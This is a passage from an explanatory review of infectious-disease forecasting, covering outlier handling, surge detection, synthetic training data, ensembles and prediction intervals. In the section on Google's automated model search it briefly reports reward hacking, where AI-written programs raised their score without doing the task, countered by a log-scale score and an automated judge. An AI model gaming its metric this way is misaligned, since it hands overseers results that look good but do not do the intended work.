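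Because the trend uses later data, the method can treat a past backlog and a past epidemic differently. In series A, following the one-week jump would add 360 to the quantity that the method minimises when it fits the trend, while ignoring the jump adds 300. The trend therefore stays at 100, and the program drops the example that ends with the backlog. In series B, ignoring the epidemic would add 1,300, while following most of it adds 460. The trend rises to 400 in week 11, so the program keeps the example that ends with the first week of the epidemic.

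*Wavelet decomposition* splits a series into a smooth component and several components with faster fluctuations. Panja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Epicasting*, used it in EWNet, which forecasts each component with a small neural network and adds up the forecasts. The model keeps the fast fluctuations, so a backlog still affects the forecast. The program also treats the series as a loop, so the components for the latest week partly depend on the first weeks of the record.

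EWNet is one of the few methods here whose forecasts have been tested on disease data. The researchers compared it with 16 other models on 15 datasets of influenza, dengue, malaria and hepatitis B. It performed best in 68% of the comparisons across all horizons, and on 10 of the 15 datasets when forecasting a year ahead. These results measure general accuracy, since the researchers did not add outliers or score surges separately. Panja and colleagues did not include EWNet among the 15 models they compared in EpiCastBench in 2026, so that benchmark does not show how EWNet compares with foundation models.

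### The argument for cleaning the data

The usual argument for removing outliers before fitting a model is that extreme values are errors, will not recur, and carry no useful information.

The first premise is often false for disease data. *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* (2026) applied several detection algorithms to monthly malaria counts and examined the months that more than one flagged. Many of the strongest anomalies occurred during periods of sustained transmission, when earlier months had also been high, rather than as isolated spikes. A one-off recording error could not produce this pattern, although a lasting change in reporting could. Deleting these months might have removed the most important part of the record.

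Removing surges as outliers can harm a forecast because epidemics return. Panja and colleagues attribute the pronounced spikes in their dengue, chikungunya and Zika data to sudden outbreaks. If the forecaster removes every past outbreak, a statistical model fitted to the remaining data won't account for outbreaks, and its prediction intervals will be too narrow for the next one. Some reporting artefacts also recur. For example, the Christmas backlog distorts reported counts every January, so a model of those counts should include it.

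Removing extreme values can improve forecasts for ordinary weeks, which gives the third premise some support. In the earlier autoregressive example, a three-week epidemic raised the estimated persistence of ordinary fluctuations from 0.2 to 0.6. But those three weeks also contain the only information about how fast incidence can rise and fall in an epidemic. If the record contains enough epidemics, a forecaster can fit separate parameters to epidemic and ordinary periods, which keeps this information without distorting the forecasts for ordinary weeks.

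The argument is therefore sound for a backlog that the agency has confirmed and does not expect to repeat. If an extreme value is unexplained, each premise needs its own evidence.

### Robust fitting without ignoring the latest count

A forecaster can fit the parameters robustly and still let the latest count have its full effect on the forecast. Fitting uses past data, where later weeks have usually shown whether a jump continued, but the forecaster must decide whether to limit the latest count before that evidence exists. Gelper and colleagues fit robustly and also limit new counts, but a program could use their robust choice of smoothing weight without the limit.

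Robust fitting can make a model more responsive to new observations. For the Canadian sales data, ordinary fitting gave a smoothing weight of 0.3 and robust fitting gave 0.7. In the hypothetical series, if the latest count is not limited, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the week 12 forecast from 190 to 310. The error then falls from 610 to 490 in series B but rises from 90 to 210 in series A.

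RobustTSF also allows this separation. Its standard form changes only the training, and the trained network receives the latest value as recorded. For test data that contain outliers, Cheng and colleagues add a step that replaces the last input with the trend if the two are far apart. With random spikes in 5% of the test data, the error was 0.190, compared with 0.258 for plain absolute-error training. None of those spikes was the start of a lasting change, so the test could not measure how much this step worsens forecasts during a surge.

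A limit on the latest count's influence can be temporary. *Detecting Outbreaks Using a Latent Field* (2024), the companion to the paper by Bridgman and colleagues, uses such a rule for outbreak alarms. A day is an outlier if its count exceeds the 99th percentile of the forecast, but the rule raises an alarm only after three outlier days in a row. In the second half of August 2020, the New Mexico data had many outlier days, but the rule raised no alarm.

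With weekly data, a forecaster could limit the influence of the first unexpected count but accept a second one in full if it deviates in the same direction. In series A, the errors would be the same as with the permanent limit. In series B, the forecast for week 12 would still be 680 cases too low, but the forecast for week 13 would be 460 cases, 60 above the actual count.

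## Methods that follow or anticipate surges

Forecasters can try to predict surges instead of limiting the influence of unexpected counts. They can let the model change faster, give it earlier data, train it on more epidemics, or build in the reasons epidemics grow and stop.

### Faster adaptation

A model with *time-varying parameters* lets the growth rate itself change from week to week. In a simple version, the forecaster keeps a growth rate g on the logarithmic scale and moves it halfway towards the latest observed growth:

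gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + 0.5 (log(Yₜ / Yₜ₋₁) − gₜ₋₁)

The forecast for the next week is the latest count times exp(gₜ). In week 11 of the two hypothetical series, the count quadruples, so the model forecasts that it will double to 800 in week 12. The table gives the forecast minus the count.

| Series | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (backlog) | +700 | −29 | −16 |
| B (epidemic) | 0 | +1,200 | +300 |

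The model forecasts the second week of the epidemic exactly, but by coincidence. It then forecasts 1,600 cases for week 13, when incidence has already fallen to 400. Fast adaptation helps a model follow a surge that has started, but does not help it predict when the surge will end.

*Change-point detection* estimates when a series began to behave differently, so that the forecaster can refit the model to only the later data. A common version adds up each week's excess over the normal level, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. The sum resets to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the normal count is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the allowance is 5 and the limit is 40. If cases start to grow by 5% a week, the sum passes 40 in the fifth week, when the count is 128. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the normal count would come a week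 later. But a backlog of 300 cases also triggers the alarm at once. Even after a real change, the forecaster has only a few weeks of data to estimate the new growth rate.

*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the forecasts of a language model trained on early COVID-19 data while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The program stores each forecast and its outcome in a memory, reviews the errors, turns recurring ones into written rules, and retrieves past cases that resemble the current situation. In tests on weekly trends in COVID-19 hospital admissions, across periods dominated by five variants, it predicted the trend correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the same language model without the memory. After a change of regime, it recovered its accuracy in two weeks instead of five.

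The CDC ensemble scored 32.5% in this test. The gap probably overstates the language model's advantage, because hub models forecast numbers of admissions and are not designed to choose between trend categories. The language model's original training data may also have included descriptions of these waves, which would not be the case in a new epidemic.

An ensemble can adapt by giving more weight to models that have recently done well. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) bases its weighting on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. It combines ten models, fitted in some tests to only ten days of data. Weights based on recent performance are least reliable at a peak, because the models that did best during growth are often those that forecast more growth. This may be one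 reason no weighted version of the FluSight ensemble consistently beat the plain median.

### Choosing models by their record at peaks

A model can have the lowest average error and still forecast peaks badly. Morbey, Todkill and colleagues (2023) therefore scored models on how well they forecast peaks in *Machine learning forecasts for seasonal epidemic peaks*. They used daily calls to England's NHS 111 helpline about coughs in children under five, which closely follow outbreaks of RSV. They trained 288 models on data from 2013 to 2019, combining eight machine learning methods with different ways of representing season and trend. Each model forecast the next 28 days, and the highest of those values was its forecast peak.

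Their *peak error* combines the errors in date and height:

peak error = [(1 + t)(1 + h) − 1] / 3

Here t is the error in days divided by 27, the largest possible error, and h is the error in height divided by the largest height error in the data. A forecast with the right height but a date 27 days too early scores 0.33, and one with the right date but half the actual height scores about 0.17. The full measure also reduces the score when both forecast and actual activity are low.

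The test periods included two unusual seasons. In the winter of 2020–21, during COVID-19 restrictions, calls peaked at 409 a day instead of the usual 2,000 or so. A delayed wave then reached 2,589 calls a day on 31 May 2021. The table shows the average peak error for models that represent the season in different ways.

| Seasonal information | Winter 2019–20 (typical) | Winter 2020–21 (no wave) | Spring 2021 (delayed wave) |
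|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Month of the year | 0.101 | 0.398 | 0.272 |
| Smooth yearly cycle | 0.096 | 0.463 | 0.258 |

The seasonal models forecast a winter peak that did not occur, then forecast a decline in spring while calls were still rising. But leaving out seasonal information more than doubled the error in the typical winter. Based on these average errors, a forecaster choosing in advance would do better without seasonal information only if more than half of all seasons were unusual. A safer choice is to run both kinds of model and treat growing disagreement between them as a warning that the season may be unusual.

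Random forests with a yearly cycle had the lowest daily errors, but none of them was the best at forecasting peaks. One likely reason is that Morbey and colleagues split the days before September 2019 at random into training and test sets. Most test days were therefore close in time to training days, which can make a random forest's daily errors smaller. The peak tests used later periods, so the random forests did not have this advantage there.

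*Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand in real-time* reports mixed results from a pilot in England in 2022–23. The forecasts correctly predicted the peak in emergency visits for acute bronchiolitis, a chest infection in young children. For calls about coughs, the November forecasts predicted a peak like those before the pandemic. Forecasts of a later, higher peak came only when calls rose sharply in early December.

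*EpiGuard* (2026) uses an AI agent to assess the evidence and select from a pool of forecasting models. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection caused by a parasite, it used 12 weeks of counts to forecast the next four and predicted the rise before the official outbreak notice. Agencies usually issue a notice after cases have begun to increase, so predicting a rise before the notice is easier than predicting it before it starts. One successful example is also not enough to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

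### Earlier signals

Some data sources respond to infections sooner than official counts do. People may search for their symptoms before seeing a doctor, and infected people can shed a virus into the sewers before they are tested. Emergency departments can often report visits within days. If such a signal runs one week ahead of hospital admissions and is also reported a week sooner, a model forecasting admissions four weeks ahead in effect has to predict only two weeks.

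In 2021, McDonald, Bien and colleagues tested this idea in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* They added five indicators, one at a time, to an autoregressive model of US cases. The indicators came from insurance claims, online symptom surveys and Google searches. Each improved the forecasts overall, but the gains were generally largest when cases were flat or falling. Only the search indicator seemed particularly helpful while cases were rising.

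More recent systems use searches to predict the timing of an outbreak instead of its size. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) combine Google searches with standard surveillance data, which they say lag one to two weeks behind current conditions. Several algorithms vote on whether an outbreak is about to start. An earlier version, in *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks* (Garrido Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2025), covers influenza-like illness and hospital admissions for influenza and RSV. It uses transfer learning, which applies patterns learned from one series to another. News coverage can also increase searches, so these systems need testing in periods of public alarm without an outbreak.

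Volunteers' reports of their own symptoms can also give early warning of a surge. According to *How a U of A tool is helping the world track flu* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), a University of Arizona team used illness reports to detect the 2025–26 influenza surge weeks before it appeared in federal laboratory data. As with the cyclosporiasis forecast, one success does not show how often such reports rise without a surge.

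Weather gives the longest warning for some diseases. In Brazil, dengue risk rises four months after a drought. Mobility data are less dependable. In the Dutch COVID-19 forecasts, they lost most of their value when restrictions reduced travel, and providers can also withdraw them. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* that many estimates of mobility and mask wearing ended in early 2022. They avoided such inputs partly because their relationship to transmission can change during an outbreak.

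Genetic sequences can reveal a new variant before total cases rise, but they arrive with a delay, so forecasters have to estimate each variant's current share. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a hub that collects these estimates and later compares them with more complete data. The definitions of the variant groups can change in the meantime, which complicates both the estimates and their scoring. The hub's first evaluation covers October 2024 to June 2025.

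Better trend estimates can also help without any new data source. A tool that CDC introduced in October 2026 reportedly identifies state-level peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches did. If influenza peaked in the last week of December and the older approach confirmed it four weeks later, the new tool would confirm it in early or mid-January, in time to help a hospital decide whether to keep extra beds open. This is different from forecasting the peak, because in early December the hospital still would not know when it would come or how high it would be.

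### Training on simulated epidemics

Real surges are too rare for a neural network to learn much from them about unfamiliar ones, but a simulator can produce as many as the modeller wants for training. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, tested this approach by forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states and Puerto Rico with networks trained on no COVID-19 data.

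The real training data were 2,167 series from before 2020 on other respiratory diseases, such as influenza, tuberculosis and diphtheria. The synthetic data came from MutAntiGen, a program that simulates individual people, their immunity and an evolving virus, so that new variants replace old ones and cause new waves. The simulations covered a wide range of parameters because nobody knows in advance what the next virus will be like.

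The simulated curves were too clean, so the team made 20 imperfect versions of each. They sped up the epidemic by varying amounts, added noise to half the versions, and added high and low outliers to some to imitate backlogs and missed reports. This produced about 36,600 series of total cases and a similar number for individual variants.

The team trained four small transformers that differed only in their data: real series, synthetic totals, synthetic variant series, or all three. Each transformer took the last 20 weekly counts and forecast the next four. The team used each one both to forecast total cases directly and to forecast each variant's cases separately, then add up the results. It estimated a variant's cases by multiplying total cases by the variant's share of sequenced samples.

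All eight combinations beat the baseline between June 2020 and December 2022. The relative WIS ranged from 0.77 for the network trained on real data and given total cases to 0.63 for the network trained on all the data and given variant cases. Training on synthetic data alone worked better than training on real data alone, and using both worked best.

The synthetic data generally kept their advantage when every network had the same number of examples, so a larger training set does not explain the result. The team also trained a classifier to tell real series from synthetic ones. When later given COVID-19 data, it classified more than 90% of the examples as synthetic. The simulated epidemics thus resembled COVID-19 more closely than the records of older diseases did, which could explain why the synthetic data were better for training.

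At the Omicron peak in early 2022, the networks given total cases for New Mexico predicted a flat line or a mild decline, while those given variant cases correctly predicted a steep fall. Osthus and colleagues suggest that a single variant follows a simpler curve than a mixture of several.

Across all states, variant data clearly improved the forecasts shortly before and during declines. Shortly before and during rises, they made little difference, and the networks given total cases tended to have slightly lower absolute errors. This is surprising because a growing variant should be visible in the sequences before total cases rise. One possible reason is that a new variant's first counts are small and noisy, leaving the network little to extrapolate from. The team also defined rises and declines in hindsight, so a general tendency to forecast declines could explain part of this pattern.

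Omicron was also difficult for these networks to forecast. Around January 2022, a few weeks of very large errors briefly raised the mean absolute error since June 2020 of a few networks above the baseline's, despite a year and a half of better forecasts.

Four of the eight combinations also had a better relative WIS than the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, which scored 0.81 between July 2020 and December 2021. Their 95% intervals contained 84% to 88% of the counts, compared with 80% for the ensemble. But this comparison ends before the Omicron peak, and it favours the networks because they used final case counts, while the hub's teams had only the data available at the time. Osthus and colleagues acknowledge that reporting delays would have made the variant-based forecasts impossible in real time. They also developed their synthetic data after the pandemic, so knowledge of COVID-19 may have influenced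 its design.

The method needs 20 weeks of counts before its first forecast, which is too long to wait at the start of a pandemic. Training a network took about 12 hours on a laptop, and a trained network produces forecasts in seconds.

Simulated epidemics can also train diffusion models, networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible epidemic remains. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) trained one partly on simulations that research teams had produced for an influenza scenario hub.

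### Damping growth before the peak

Many statistical models extend recent growth without any reason for it to stop. Gibson and colleagues add one with a method they call *epimodulation*. It multiplies each forecast by a factor that shrinks as the forecast number of cases adds up:

new forecast = original forecast × exp(−θ × sum of the original forecasts up to that week)

The form comes from compartmental models, in which growth slows as susceptible people become infected. If the latest count is 100 and the original model forecasts a doubling every week, setting θ to 0.0005 changes the forecasts as follows.

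| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| With epimodulation | 181 | 296 | 397 | 357 |

The program chooses the θ that would have given the lowest squared errors in past forecasts. Before the first wave has slowed, the best value is zero, so the method changes nothing. It would not help in week 11 of series B, where the record contains no earlier epidemic.

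Gibson and colleagues tested the method on US hospital admissions for COVID-19 from October 2020 to September 2023 and for influenza from January 2022 to May 2023. The table shows how much the method reduced the mean absolute error. The peak periods are January and February 2022 for COVID-19, and November 2022 to February 2023 for influenza.

| Disease and model | All weeks | Peak period | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
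|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| COVID-19, Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| COVID-19, spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |
| Influenza, ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Influenza, Holt-Winters | 17.7% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Influenza, spline | 23.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |

A spline model, which fits a smooth curve through the counts, improved the COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

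The results for all weeks are better evidence than those for the peaks, because any method that lowers forecasts looks good in a period chosen for containing a peak. But even the overall COVID-19 results depend heavily on the Omicron wave, since its two months, about 6% of the test period, account for roughly 40% to 55% of the total reduction in error, depending on the model.

Epimodulation can only lower a forecast, so it cannot anticipate the start of a surge. It also makes forecasts turn down sooner, which would have made many of the German forecasts of 2024–25 worse. Despite its origin, the formula adds up only the forecast cases, not the people already infected, so it reduces large forecasts without estimating how many people are still susceptible.

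### Hybrids, behaviour and scenarios

A hybrid model combines a neural network with a transmission model. In one design, the network estimates how the transmission rate changes, and a renewal or compartmental equation converts that rate into infections. In another, called a *physics-informed neural network*, training penalises forecasts that violate the transmission equations. The equations can prevent impossible forecasts, such as more infections than there are people to infect. But they can also lead to wrong forecasts if they leave out the cause of a surge, such as a variant that infects people who were immune.

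Ordinary transmission models also leave out people's reactions to the epidemic. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to supply them. The language model estimates how much contact different age groups would have under current conditions, and the transmission model uses these estimates to project hospital admissions. The language model then uses the projected admissions to update the contact estimates for the following week. Rising admissions can thus make the simulated population more cautious. The alarm function described by Ward and colleagues has a similar effect, but it uses a fixed formula.

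The paper tested four-week forecasts from 13 starting dates between September and December 2020, a period that included a rise, a second national lockdown and a decline. It compared them with ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a version of the model driven by mobility data. Although the forecasts treated future policy as unknown, the language model, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, and its training data probably included accounts of the lockdown and its effects. A test on an epidemic that occurred after the language model was trained would rule out any benefit from such accounts.

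Future policy is a problem for every model of this kind, because governments decide it in response to events. *EpiWorld* (2026) compares two versions of each of five existing epidemic models, one without policy information and one given the strength of restrictions in each week. The tests cover simulated epidemics and the US Omicron wave, with projections 12 weeks ahead. This comparison can measure how much policy information helps, but a real-time forecaster would not know the restrictions for those 12 weeks.

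A *scenario* is a projection based on a stated assumption, such as how many people will be admitted to hospital if schools stay open, so forecasters don't have to guess whether the assumption will hold. For the 2025–26 season, CDC prepared two COVID-19 scenarios, one with and one without a new variant that could partly evade immunity. The modelling suggested that such a variant could change the height of the peak but not its timing. A hospital could therefore prepare for the same weeks in both cases and decide on the number of beds later.

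Stating the policy assumption behind a projection does not remove other errors. Among the international projections by Houdroge and colleagues, about half of those with a correct policy assumption still failed.

### Google's automated model search

The AI model from Google that ranked first in CDC's 2025–26 influenza evaluation came from a system that writes and tests forecasting programs automatically. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe the system, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). It works in a loop:

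1. Researchers provide a description of the task, the data and a score to improve, such as the WIS. They can add ideas from published papers.
2. A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it and calculates its score.
3. A search algorithm chooses which of the existing programs to develop further. It favours high scores but also tries less explored alternatives, so that the search can back out of a dead end.
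4. The language model rewrites the chosen program, and the loop repeats.

Aygün and colleagues also gave the system short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub, and its versions of six of them beat the originals. They then had it merge pairs of methods into new ones.

In the main test, on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, the system repeatedly used the previous six weeks of data to select a model. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. This window is a weakness at the start of a surge, because a model can score best over six quiet weeks without being able to forecast growth.

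The apparent 11% improvement came from a difference in the data. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, point out that Google's model used the final, corrected counts, while the ensemble had only the counts published at the time. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised. A relative WIS below 1 means Google's model did better than the ensemble.

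| Later revision of the latest count | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

When the latest count was almost final, the two were equally good. The largest weekly gain came for 28 December 2024, during the holidays, when reports are especially unreliable. In the nine cases with the largest revisions, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and Google's was 88. The analysis therefore gives a rough idea of how much errors in the latest count can harm a forecast.

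The 2025–26 results do not have this problem because Google submitted its forecasts in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system generated varied models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and that an ensemble of them consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. The system had little past RSV data to learn from. Bracher and Funk call this performance convincing and note that Google had substantially revised the method, which now combines several models instead of selecting one.

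Martinson and colleagues found that the search had to optimise a score on the logarithmic scale to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a program improves its score without doing the task as intended. They also had an automated judge check that each program implemented the epidemiological theory it was supposed to use.

The evidence on how Google's model performs during rapid change is indirect. It ranked at or near the top of public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, according to Google Research (2026). The leaderboards used the WIS on the logarithmic scale, and a model that often predicted growth late would have had difficulty ranking that high. But one influenza season contains only one national rise and one national peak. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, is also a co-author of the technical paper, although CDC made its own evaluation.

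The 2026–27 season is a harder test because influenza arrived so early. Google's archived forecasts from September to November 2026 could show whether its models detected the rise before the hub's ensemble did, and how many false rises they predicted.

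## Stating uncertainty near turning points

To forecast a peak, a forecaster has to judge from a few noisy counts how quickly growth is slowing. Suppose an epidemic produces 100, 200 and 360 cases in three successive weeks. The weekly growth factor has fallen by 10%, from 2 to 1.8. If it keeps falling by 10% a week, weekly incidence will peak at about 1,400 cases. The table shows the same calculation with the third count 5% lower or higher.

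| Third count | Forecast for the next week | Peak | Weeks until the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 500 | 670 | 3 |
| 360 | 583 | 1,400 | 5 |
| 378 | 675 | 9,900 | 11 |

The highest and lowest forecasts for the next week are each about 15% away from the middle one, but the highest forecast peak is 15 times the lowest. Late reports can easily change a recent count by 5%.

### Spain in March 2020

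Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found the same sensitivity in Spain's first COVID-19 wave. They fitted a compartmental model, in which susceptible people move in and out of confinement, to daily active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. A strict enough lockdown ends the growth, while a weaker one only slows it. The curve bends downwards at first in both cases, so the bend doesn't show which is happening.

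The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak and a 74% chance that cases would keep growing. Its 95% interval included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the fit with artificial data that contained no errors or gaps. The possible futures still varied widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow them. They conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem and that forecasters can give only probabilities.

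The strength of this conclusion depends on the model. Error-free data from known equations should in principle determine the parameters exactly, but the fitting method always allows for some noise. The artificial data were also generated with parameters from the Spanish fit, which imply that each infected person at first infects about 20 others, far more than most estimates for the original virus. Independent evidence on how long people stay infectious could have ruled out some of the possible futures.

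Chance adds uncertainty even when the parameters are known, especially in small outbreaks. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines outbreaks that die out because each case infects fewer than one other person on average. When an outbreak starts from a single case and that average is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean. With an average of 0.8, for example, the mean is 5 cases and the standard deviation is 13. With 100 first cases, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 134, so chance matters much less once an epidemic is large.

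The timing of an epidemic can be easier to forecast than its size. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites research on meningitis in which a seasonal wind pattern predicted when epidemics occurred but not how large they became.

### Permutation entropy

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, measured predictability without choosing a forecasting model. They used *permutation entropy*, which depends only on the order of neighbouring counts. Three different counts have six possible orders, such as low-middle-high or high-low-middle. If pᵢ is the share of three-week groups with order i, the entropy is

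H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 6

and the predictability is 1 − H. A series that always rises uses one order and has a predictability of 1. A random series uses all six about equally often and has a predictability near 0.

An outbreak with weekly counts of 10, 20, 40, 80, 60, 30, 15 and 8 has six overlapping groups of three weeks. Two rise throughout, three fall throughout, and one (40, 80, 60) has the peak in the middle. The shares are 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.56 and a predictability of 0.44.

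Scarpino and Petri applied the measure, with groups of varying length, to decades of weekly US data on nine diseases, including measles, influenza and polio. Most single outbreaks were predictable, but predictability fell as the series grew longer, which they attribute to changes in how the diseases spread. Measles in Texas, for example, became less predictable after vaccination began.

A short series can look predictable because it contains few groups of weeks. A ten-week series has only eight groups of three consecutive weeks, so the six possible orders cannot all appear equally often. Scarpino and Petri tested for this effect by simulating series with the same short-term patterns but fixed rules, and found that these did not show the same fall in predictability. *EpiFlow* uses the measure to decide how many recent weeks of data to train a model on.

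Permutation entropy doesn't account for the size of the counts, which seriously limits its use for surges. The counts 10, 11, 12 and 13 have the same entropy as 10, 20, 40 and 80. High predictability therefore doesn't mean that forecasters can predict the height of a peak.

Measured predictability also depends on how many weeks are grouped together. Adiga and colleagues found high entropy, and therefore low predictability, in most of the more than 10,000 outbreaks they studied. They always used groups of three weeks, whereas Scarpino and Petri searched for the group length that gave the lowest entropy.

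A predictability limit for one series may not hold when a forecaster adds other data. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, links high entropy to poor forecasts only when the forecasts use the series alone. In the earlier example of a new variant, counts of the variant showed the coming surge while total cases were still falling. Scarpino and Petri themselves recommend using models that draw on several data sources and updating them as an outbreak develops.

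### Why intervals are too narrow

Forecasters usually estimate the width of a prediction interval from past errors, and most past weeks were calm. If counts have changed by at most 20 cases a week for a year, the interval will extend about 20 cases in each direction, and a rise of 300 will fall far outside it.

Many methods also calculate uncertainty intervals as if the fitted model were correct, allowing only for noise around it. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) tested these simple intervals on simulated influenza, where the true reproduction number was known. The 95% intervals contained it only 51% of the time. Across six levels from 50% to 95%, the coverage of the simple intervals was off by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 4 for intervals based on the method's past errors.

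Models also make many of the same errors, because most use the same published counts and many extend the recent trend. When a new variant arrives, their forecasts all go wrong in the same week. Agreement between 20 such models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between 20 independent ones.

Because of these weaknesses, a flat baseline can beat a more detailed model. Suppose the latest count is 400 and the next is 800. The table shows the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, for forecasts with a median and one 80% interval.

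| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 400 | 100–700 | 240 |
| Detailed model | 500 | 470–530 | 284 |
| Detailed model, wider interval | 500 | 200–800 | 140 |

The detailed model has the better median and scores worse only because its interval is so narrow. In a calm week, when the count stays at 400, as both models forecast, the narrow interval scores 4 and the baseline's scores 40. The ideal interval would therefore be narrow in calm weeks and wide when a surge is possible.

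A model with wide intervals can still be competitive. Mathis and colleagues found that almost all influenza models were overconfident in 2021–23, except UMass-trends_ensemble. Its 95% intervals contained 97% of the counts in the first season and 89% in the second, and it beat the baseline in both.

### Mean, median and trained ensembles

An ensemble can reduce the damage from a bad model, depending on how it combines the forecasts. Suppose five models forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 800 cases for next week. Their mean is 252 and their median is 120.

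| Count next week | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (the fifth model has gone astray) | 132 | 0 |
| 800 (only the fifth model is right) | 548 | 680 |

The median has a high breakdown point, so a single faulty forecast hardly changes it, but neither does a forecast from the only model that detects an epidemic. The mean does slightly better in the epidemic but still misses most of it.

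Forecasters can also keep all five forecasts as possible outcomes, each with a probability of 20%. This *mixture* gives a 20% chance of 800 cases, which is more useful to a hospital than a single forecast of 120 or 252. But a faulty forecast would also get a 20% chance, so someone would have to screen the models first.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of combining the US hub's forecasts. The equally weighted mean usually scored about as well as the median but occasionally failed badly. One failure followed a reporting artefact in Ohio, whose data on 15 February 2021 contained a large spike in deaths that a revision moved to earlier dates within a week. As a result, the models' forecasts for Ohio differed by several orders of magnitude. The hub had already switched from the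 mean to the median in July 2020.

*Trained* ensembles give more weight to models that have recently done well. Ray and colleagues used the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and calculated the weights as

wₘ = exp(−θ sₘ) / Σ exp(−θ sⱼ)

where sₘ is model m's relative WIS and the sum covers all ten models. If θ is 0, all weights are equal. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with 1.2. The program chose θ each week from past performance.

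From May 2021 to March 2022, the trained ensembles were better than the untrained ones for deaths but worse for cases. The models for deaths could use reported cases as an early signal, and some did well consistently. The best models for cases changed from one phase of a wave to the next. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score. It then forecast further growth as the wave began to decline, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble began giving Karlen-pypm more weight just as its forecasts became worse. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during Omicron.

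Capping each model's weight improved the case forecasts considerably, mostly around peaks, and caps of 20% to 30% worked best. Ray and colleagues tested this after the fact, so the evidence is weaker than for their main comparison, but the hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022. In Europe, the trained ensembles were worse for both cases and deaths, possibly because many models covered only a few countries.

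The newer influenza comparison by Frutos and colleagues also gave mixed results. Ray and colleagues suggest choosing ensemble weights according to the recent trend, so that a model good at forecasting growth gets more weight while incidence is rising. This could help at the start of a wave, but it would still require detecting the peak in time to change the weights.

Screening out extreme forecasts carries a similar risk. Ray and colleagues point out that sometimes only one or two models correctly forecast exponential growth, and screening could remove them.

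### Adaptive conformal inference

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors, whatever the model. The standard version guarantees the stated coverage if the weeks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is not true of an epidemic. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the intervals after each forecast:

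1. The program collects the past distances between forecast and count.
2. It finds the distance that a share 1 − αₜ of them do not exceed. At first, αₜ equals the target miss rate α, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval.
3. It extends the new interval by this distance on both sides of the forecast.
4. When the count arrives, it updates αₜ and returns to the first step.

The update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

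Here errₜ is 1 if the count fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how much αₜ changes each time. After a miss, αₜ falls and the program uses a larger past error, which widens the interval. After a hit, αₜ rises slightly.

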